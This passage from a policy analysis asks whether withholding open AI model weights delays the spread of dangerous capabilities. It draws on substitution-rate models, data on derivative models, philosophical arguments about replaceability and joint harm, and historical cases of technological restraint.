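As in Commey's formula for the defender-first window, each group finds a substitute at a constant rate, here λ_i a year for group *i*. The chance that the group has one by time *t* is

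1 − e^(−λ_i *t*)

Publication would give the group the model for certain. If the capability's usefulness to the group is *q*_i, publication adds on average

*q*_i × e^(−λ_i *t*)

The rate λ_i is the sum of the rates for theft, distillation, rival releases and every other route. For example, if rival releases contributed 0.50 per year, distillation 0.30 and theft 0.15, the total would be 0.95 and the average wait 12.6 months. Perfect security against theft would lengthen the wait only to 15 months, because the other routes would remain open.

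Commey assumes a rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, or average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. If the capability is equally useful to everyone and opportunistic adversaries have no substitute, publication adds these shares of its usefulness:

| Time since publication | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunistic adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
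| 1 year | 0.39 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 years | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1.00 |

After a year, sophisticated adversaries would have had a 61% chance of finding a substitute anyway, so publication gives them on average only 39% of the capability's usefulness, compared with 50% for defenders. On these assumptions, people who complain of asymmetric compliance are right that withholding hurts defenders more than it hurts the most capable attackers.

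The result depends on which side finds substitutes faster and how useful the capability is to each. In Commey's counterexample, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, so after a year publication adds 0.82 for adversaries and only 0.22 for defenders. At the baseline rates, adversaries gain more from publication after a year if the capability is over 1.28 times as useful to them as to defenders. Commey's baseline ratio is about 1.16, which narrows the defenders' lead after a year to 0.47 against 0.43.

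This result does not imply that developers should publish weights, because opportunistic adversaries gain the most from publication. Suppose a unit of capability lets defenders prevent as much harm as it lets sophisticated adversaries cause. After a year, publication has a net benefit of 0.50 − 0.39, or 0.11, before counting anyone else. That benefit disappears if the opportunistic group as a whole causes more than 11% as much harm per unit of capability as the sophisticated group does. But defenders may prevent more harm per unit than assumed here, in which case publication could still have a net benefit despite a good deal of opportunistic misuse.

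The figure of 1.00 also has a weakness. Opportunistic adversaries can get an equivalent model as soon as a rival publishes one, so their rate is not zero when open releases are frequent. If a rival were certain to publish one after six months, the original developer's publication would affect access only until then. The 1.00 is more realistic for a capability that nobody else publishes or that developers remove from their open models.

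Commey also considers a state that already has a substitute for the model. Withholding the weights then takes nothing from that state and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. Publishing them is still worse if the opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses it causes outweigh its benefits, including those to defenders.

### Four policies compared

Commey ranks four complete policies by welfare, two of which publish the weights immediately. A policy's welfare is its benefits minus its harms, with later benefits and harms counting for less, minus a one-time penalty for irreversible losses. Welfare has no natural unit, and a figure closer to zero is better.

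| Policy | Welfare at baseline values | Share of 2,048 cases in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Give selected defenders the model first, then publish with safeguards | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Keep access under the developer's control | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Publish at once with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

At the model's baseline values, the best policy is to give defenders a head start of 1.72 years, close to the two-year maximum it allows. Commey warns against treating this figure as a recommendation. The 2,048 cases vary 13 inputs, including the substitution rates, the amount of opportunistic misuse and the speed of defenders' work.

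Supporters of open weights could cite the 81.7% of cases in which one of the three policies that eventually publish was best, and supporters of withholding could cite the 49.6% in which one of the two policies that begin by restricting access was best. Commey chose a range for each input and spread the cases evenly across those ranges, without evidence that the real values are equally likely to fall anywhere within them. Each percentage is therefore the share of the chosen input combinations that favour a policy, not the probability that the policy is right.

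The percentages depend heavily on the ranges assumed. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of cases with narrower ranges and 32.3% with wider ones, where it trailed publishing with safeguards by only about one percentage point. The model comes from a single preprint, and nobody has measured the rates it needs, so it is more useful for finding out which assumptions matter than for estimating how often each policy is best. Controlled access was best in only 2.5% of cases in the lowest quarter of the range for opportunistic misuse, but in 38.2% in the highest quarter. The speed of substitution by sophisticated adversaries had a smaller effect, with controlled access best in 25.3% of cases in the slowest quarter and 12.9% in the fastest.

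Publishing with safeguards also depends on the doubtful baseline assumption that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, even though sophisticated users can remove them. If people can easily download a version without them, like those Tse and colleagues described, the safeguards will deter far fewer opportunistic users. The policy will then come closer to publishing with minimal restrictions, which was best in only 6.8% of cases.

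## Whether open releases cause the diffusion they are said to follow

In Commey's model, rivals find or publish substitutes at a fixed rate, whatever the original developer does. A single company deciding about its own weights can reasonably assume this, but developers as a group cannot, because the rate depends on their own decisions. Each may be publishing only because it expects the others to. Each release can also speed up later ones by giving other developers weights, training data and methods. People who call withholding futile may therefore be citing a spread of capabilities that open releases helped to cause.

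### Weights that later developers build on

A developer can skip most of the cost of training by starting from weights that someone else has published. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) counts a model as derived from another only if its developer further trained, compressed or merged the other model's weights, so copying a model's design or code does not count.

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 also included six smaller models. To make them, DeepSeek started with weights supplied by two competitors, using four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models, and trained them on R1's answers. Other people then built on DeepSeek's versions. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026), which traces models' ancestry on Hugging Face, lists 21 models derived from the smallest of the six. Some lines of descent in that collection include three rounds of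 fine-tuning.

Governments have helped pay for models built on openly released weights. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*, the Japanese company Rakuten launched Rakuten AI 3.0 in March 2026 as Japan's largest model, partly funded by a national AI programme. Its configuration files showed that Rakuten had built it on DeepSeek V3. The same programme funded a model that the laboratory Abeja built on Qwen, and Singapore's flagship model, Sea-Lion, also uses Qwen. Rakuten could download V3 for free, whereas DeepSeek had used millions of dollars' worth of computing on the final training run alone.

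*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open models and the models derived from them. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Over the same period, the share built on European models, mostly Mistral's, fell from 58% to 4%. Llama's share peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell to 11%.

Those changes suggest that base models are replaceable. People moved to a better one when it appeared, so if Alibaba had kept Qwen private, many of them would probably have used Llama or Mistral instead. One company's decision to release its weights may therefore have had little effect on how many derivatives people made, though they could not have made any if every developer had kept its weights private.

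Most of this reuse happens well below the frontier. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accounted for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand tracked. Rakuten and Sea-Lion made existing abilities available to more people and in more languages, but they are not evidence that open weights helped anyone reach a new frontier capability sooner.

### Training data, methods and pressure to publish

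Tom's Hardware's example of Thinking Machines and Kimi K2.5 suggests that an open model's answers can help a developer that doesn't want its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run K2.5 privately, so when Moonshot published the weights, it permanently gave up the kind of defences that Anthropic uses to protect Claude.

Methods spread separately from weights. For example, Alibaba reportedly used DeepSeek's published ideas in Qwen3. Counts of derived models don't include such borrowing. A developer could also publish either the weights or the methods alone. A criminal needs only the weights, but a rival laboratory may learn more from a detailed technical report.

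Releases may also put pressure on competitors to publish. Z.AI's leaders changed their policy after seeing R1's success. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) observes that OpenAI and Google released open-weight models after R1, and that more Chinese companies entered the competition. Google is a poor example because it was already publishing its Gemma models before R1. The timing is more suggestive for OpenAI, whose gpt-oss, in August 2025, was its first open-weight release since GPT-2 in 2019. Competition may have persuaded OpenAI to publish gpt-oss, but the company kept its best models private, and the larger gpt-oss model was small enough to run on one 80 GB chip.

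*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) describes economic research that treats open-sourcing as a strategic response to competitors, for instance to enter markets where customers care most about price. Commey explains why such decisions may be bad for everyone else. A company gains when its free model becomes a standard or destroys the market for a rival's product, while other people are harmed by its misuse. He adds that a company that earns money from controlled access may instead withhold a model that society would be better off having.

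Competition does not always lead to more openness, as Alibaba's and Meta's recent moves towards closed models show. Each open release changes what competitors stand to gain from publishing, but some will respond by trying to sell models similar to those available for free.

### How much one release speeds up the next

There is very little evidence on the size of these effects. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) examined language-model researchers' activity on GitHub after Meta released LLaMA in February 2023. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in one group's behaviour with the change in another's over the same period. Activity dipped in the week of the release and then picked up. The paper suggests that an open model can prompt further research as well as replace weaker models.

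The paper disclaims any strong conclusion about cause. Its short-term test covered only the 17 days after the release, ending just before OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March. That window includes the leak of 3 March, so the test can't separate the effect of Meta's approved access from that of the leak. GitHub contributions measure how busy researchers were, but they don't show how much sooner anyone built a better model.

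The closest thing to an estimate in months is Rethink Priorities' rough figure of six months for GPT-3, but it concerns published papers, and no comparable figure exists for published weights. Without one, one can say that open releases help later developers, but not whether the current lag between closed and open models would be a month or a year longer if the releases had stopped in 2024.

### What closed developers also spread

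Supporters of open weights can fairly reply that closed developers spread capabilities too, for instance by selling access to models that rivals then distil. If Anthropic's allegations against Alibaba are right, some of Claude's skills are now in published Qwen weights, and anyone who builds on those weights gets them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), pointed out that ideas also spread through conference papers and through staff and interns who move between companies.

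These channels weaken the claim that open releases are the main cause of diffusion. A release may still add to it, because a download supplies the whole model, while a former employee or a set of transcripts supplies only part of what a rival needs.

Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing source code, algorithms and scientific ideas, which leading laboratories published much more freely in 2017 than they do now. He expected a small increase in openness to have at most a modest effect on the speed of AI development. A rule that forced every developer to be open could even slow progress, because companies that cannot profit from their ideas have less reason to pay for research. But copying takes time and effort, so an inventor would keep a short advantage even in a fully open system.

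He was more concerned about how close the race would become. If everyone has the same algorithms, competitors differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them will be near the front. Suppose a developer needs six months after finishing an advanced system to make it safe. With a year's lead, it can take that time and still be first, but with a two-month lead, taking the time would let a less careful rival overtake it. A safety measure that makes the system slower causes the same problem. A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include one that goes ahead without safeguards.

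In *AI arms race*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman reach a similar result with a mathematical model of teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Adding teams can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Giving the teams more information also increases it. Bostrom nevertheless saw a political benefit in a closer race, because a small group would be less likely to keep the gains of advanced AI for itself.

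Much of this argument depends on openness removing most of the differences between competitors. Open algorithms alone would not do that today, since American companies have far more computing power than Chinese ones. Publishing weights removes more of them, because it gives rivals the product of that computing power. A leader that publishes every model shortens its lead, so it gains less time by withholding the next one. This is another way that publishing can make the futility argument truer.

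### Six developers with the same model

Suppose six developers can all publish a given dangerous capability. Each does so at a rate of once a year, so that any one of them alone would take 12 months on average. If they act independently, their rates add up, and the average wait for the first release is

12 ÷ 6 = 2 months

| Developers that abstain | Average wait for a release | Delay gained from the last one to abstain |
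|---|---|---|
| None | 2 months | – |
| 1 | 2.4 months | 12 days |
| 2 | 3 months | 18 days |
| 3 | 4 months | 1 month |
| 4 | 6 months | 2 months |
| 5 | 12 months | 6 months |
| 6 | No release by these developers | – |

A developer that abstains alone delays diffusion by 12 days, which hardly looks worth the trouble, and all six developers can correctly work this out. Yet if five of them abstained, their combined delay would be ten months. One developer's decision to abstain can add 12 days or six months, depending on how many others have already abstained, so an agreement becomes more valuable with every developer that joins.

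The calculation assumes that the developers don't influence one another. Commey's model also assumes this, and he lists the absence of common shocks and of learning between actors as limitations. Dropping the assumption can change the answer a great deal.

In an extreme case, capabilities arrive in ten generations, and nobody can start on one generation until somebody has published the previous one. The tenth generation then arrives after an average of 20 months if all six developers publish, 24 months if one abstains throughout, and ten years if five do. One developer's abstention delays each generation by 12 days, and this adds up to four months because every release has to wait for the earlier ones.

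In reality, followers can usually train their own base model, only more slowly. Suppose one developer has a base model that would double the rate at which the other five publish the dangerous capability, from 0.5 to 1 a year each. If the developer publishes the base, the other five take 2.4 months on average. If it withholds the base and no equivalent ever appears, they take 4.8 months. But somebody else might publish an equivalent. If the five publish substitute bases at a combined rate of five a year, the average wait in years is

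1 ÷ (2.5 + 5) + [5 ÷ (2.5 + 5)] × (1 ÷ 5) ≈ 0.27

or 3.2 months. The first term is the wait until somebody publishes either the capability or a new base. The second is the chance that the base comes first, multiplied by the further wait after that. Withholding the base therefore still buys 24 days, even though rivals would replace it within 2.4 months on average.

Competitors may also react to a developer's decision to withhold its weights. If the other five became less eager to publish and their rates fell from 1 to 0.8, the average wait would be three months, and withholding would have added a month instead of 12 days. If they saw a gap in the market and their rates rose to 1.2, the average wait would be two months again, and withholding would have added no delay. The second reaction is quite plausible for a company like Z.AI, which publishes partly to become better known.

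One developer's restraint can matter even less when the releases share a cause. If all six developers were waiting for the same export licence and planned to publish on the day it was granted, five releases would spread the capability just as well as six.

### "If I don't, someone will"

Philosophers call this an argument from replaceability. The developer reasons that a rival will publish an equivalent model anyway, so its own release makes almost no difference to how much harm people do. Because it thinks only that difference matters, it concludes that it may as well publish and take the benefits.

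The first step is often too strong. A replacement may come later, do less or cost more to run, and in the example above even a near-certain replacement left a gap of 12 days. If the capability could help kill many people, that delay might be worth having. The developer's release may also be one reason the rival publishes.

Some developers add that the replacement would be worse, because a rival would publish with fewer safeguards. Bernard Williams described a similar dilemma in 1973. George, a chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job developing them, and if he refuses, someone more enthusiastic will take it. Williams thought that judging only by outcomes leads far too quickly to the conclusion that George should accept, as if it made no difference to George that he would be doing the work himself. The developers' argument is also weaker in practice, because George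 would keep the enthusiast out by taking the job, while a careful release would not stop a careless rival from publishing a week later.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit criticised the final step, that only the difference made by a single act matters. In one of his examples, each of a thousand torturers presses a button that increases the pain of each of a thousand victims by an imperceptible amount. Together, the presses leave the victims in agony. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act harms nobody by itself.

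Parfit thought that replaceability sometimes mattered. In another of his examples, four people are needed to rescue a hundred trapped miners, and a fifth is ready to step in. He held that one of the four should leave the miners to the others if she can save ten more people elsewhere. A developer could likewise argue that it should stop guarding a model that is about to be public anyway and put the effort into defences.

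Parfit attributed a joint harm to the smallest group whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. If six developers publish and nobody else could have spread the capability, that group is all six, and none can excuse itself by saying that the other five published too. If thieves would have leaked the weights at about the same time, the developers could not have prevented the harm even by acting together, and the case for blaming them is much weaker. Their responsibility therefore depends partly on how good their security is.

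Parfit's argument assigns responsibility, but it doesn't make the other five developers stop. A developer that accepts it and abstains alone still delays the first release by only 12 days on average. It could instead promise to withhold its weights for as long as nobody else has published an equivalent model. If the other five ignore the promise, the developer waits an average of 2.4 months before it can publish too. If all six make the promise and keep it, nobody publishes. The weak point is the word "equivalent", which a company eager to publish could interpret loosely.

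### Risks that add up

Companies and governments face a problem like that of Parfit's torturers when they assess releases. In January 2025, the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge open models by their marginal risk. Its successor, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, warns that successive releases can add up to a substantial increase in total risk even if each one looks acceptable.

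A rule that permits any release adding no more than 5% to the existing risk can still let risk grow quickly. If six developers each publish twice a year and use the whole allowance every time, risk grows by about 80% in a year (1.05^12 ≈ 1.80) and more than triples in two. No release breaks the rule, because each developer compares its model with a world that already contains the previous one.

NTIA's test counts public weights as part of the baseline, so once one developer has published a dangerous model, the marginal risk of publishing a similar one is close to zero. The least careful developer can therefore lower the standard for everyone else, and more careful developers can follow without failing the test.

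Tse and colleagues accept the point about accumulation, which is notable given Z.AI's part in their framework. They recommend that developers periodically review whether the trend in capabilities has changed what is safe to release. But they also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the closed frontier. Models more capable than any closed one get the most intensive evaluation, and models well below the frontier get only light checks. As the closed frontier rises, an open model of a given ability moves into a category with less testing, although it is no less dangerous in itself.

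Their framework partly addresses this with red lines, which are outcomes they treat as unacceptable whatever other models can do. A release that crosses one should not go ahead, even if its marginal risk is small. In principle, a fixed limit prevents the gradual build-up of risk, but it can seem unfair or pointless to the developer that reaches it last, whose model may add little to what people can already download. Regulators could use marginal risk to judge whether stopping one more release would help, and cumulative risk to judge whether the series of releases should continue under the present rules.

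### Technologies that people have held back

History has counterexamples to a stronger version of the futility argument, that someone always builds and spreads a valuable technology in the end. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now, and South Africa built several and then dismantled them. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996 and announced cloned monkeys in 2018, but nobody has credibly reported the birth of a cloned human.

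The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, by the research group AI Impacts, collects cases in which somebody could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back because of harm to others. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases it has investigated, with its estimates of what people gave up.

| Technology | Estimated value | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
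| Geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the necessary experiments |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, helped by accidents |
| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives for COVID-19 | Ethics boards |

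These cases refute the claim that large incentives always overcome restraint. They don't show how often restraint succeeds, because AI Impacts looked for successes and did not count the failures. It lists nuclear weapons and human genetic engineering only as plausible cases that it has not investigated. Restraint on human genetic engineering has already been seriously breached. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Restraint can also do harm, since AI Impacts estimates that holding back nuclear power and vaccine trials led to many deaths.

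The usual reply is that software differs from nuclear weapons because copying it costs nothing. A country that wants a nuclear weapon still needs enriched uranium, even though nine others already have one, whereas a single developer that publishes its model's weights gives them to everyone.

Near-universal restraint can therefore limit the spread of nuclear weapons yet fail to limit the spread of model weights. If 20 countries each have a 5% chance of building a nuclear weapon, on average one will, and the other 19 will still not have one. If 20 developers each have a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous model, there is a 64% chance that at least one will, and then anyone can have it.

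Until that first release, however, only developers with very large numbers of chips can make a frontier model, which sets it apart from ordinary software. Restraint works better when there are fewer such developers. With three capable developers instead of 20, the chance of a release falls from 64% to 14%. Every open release that helps another company towards the frontier raises that chance again.
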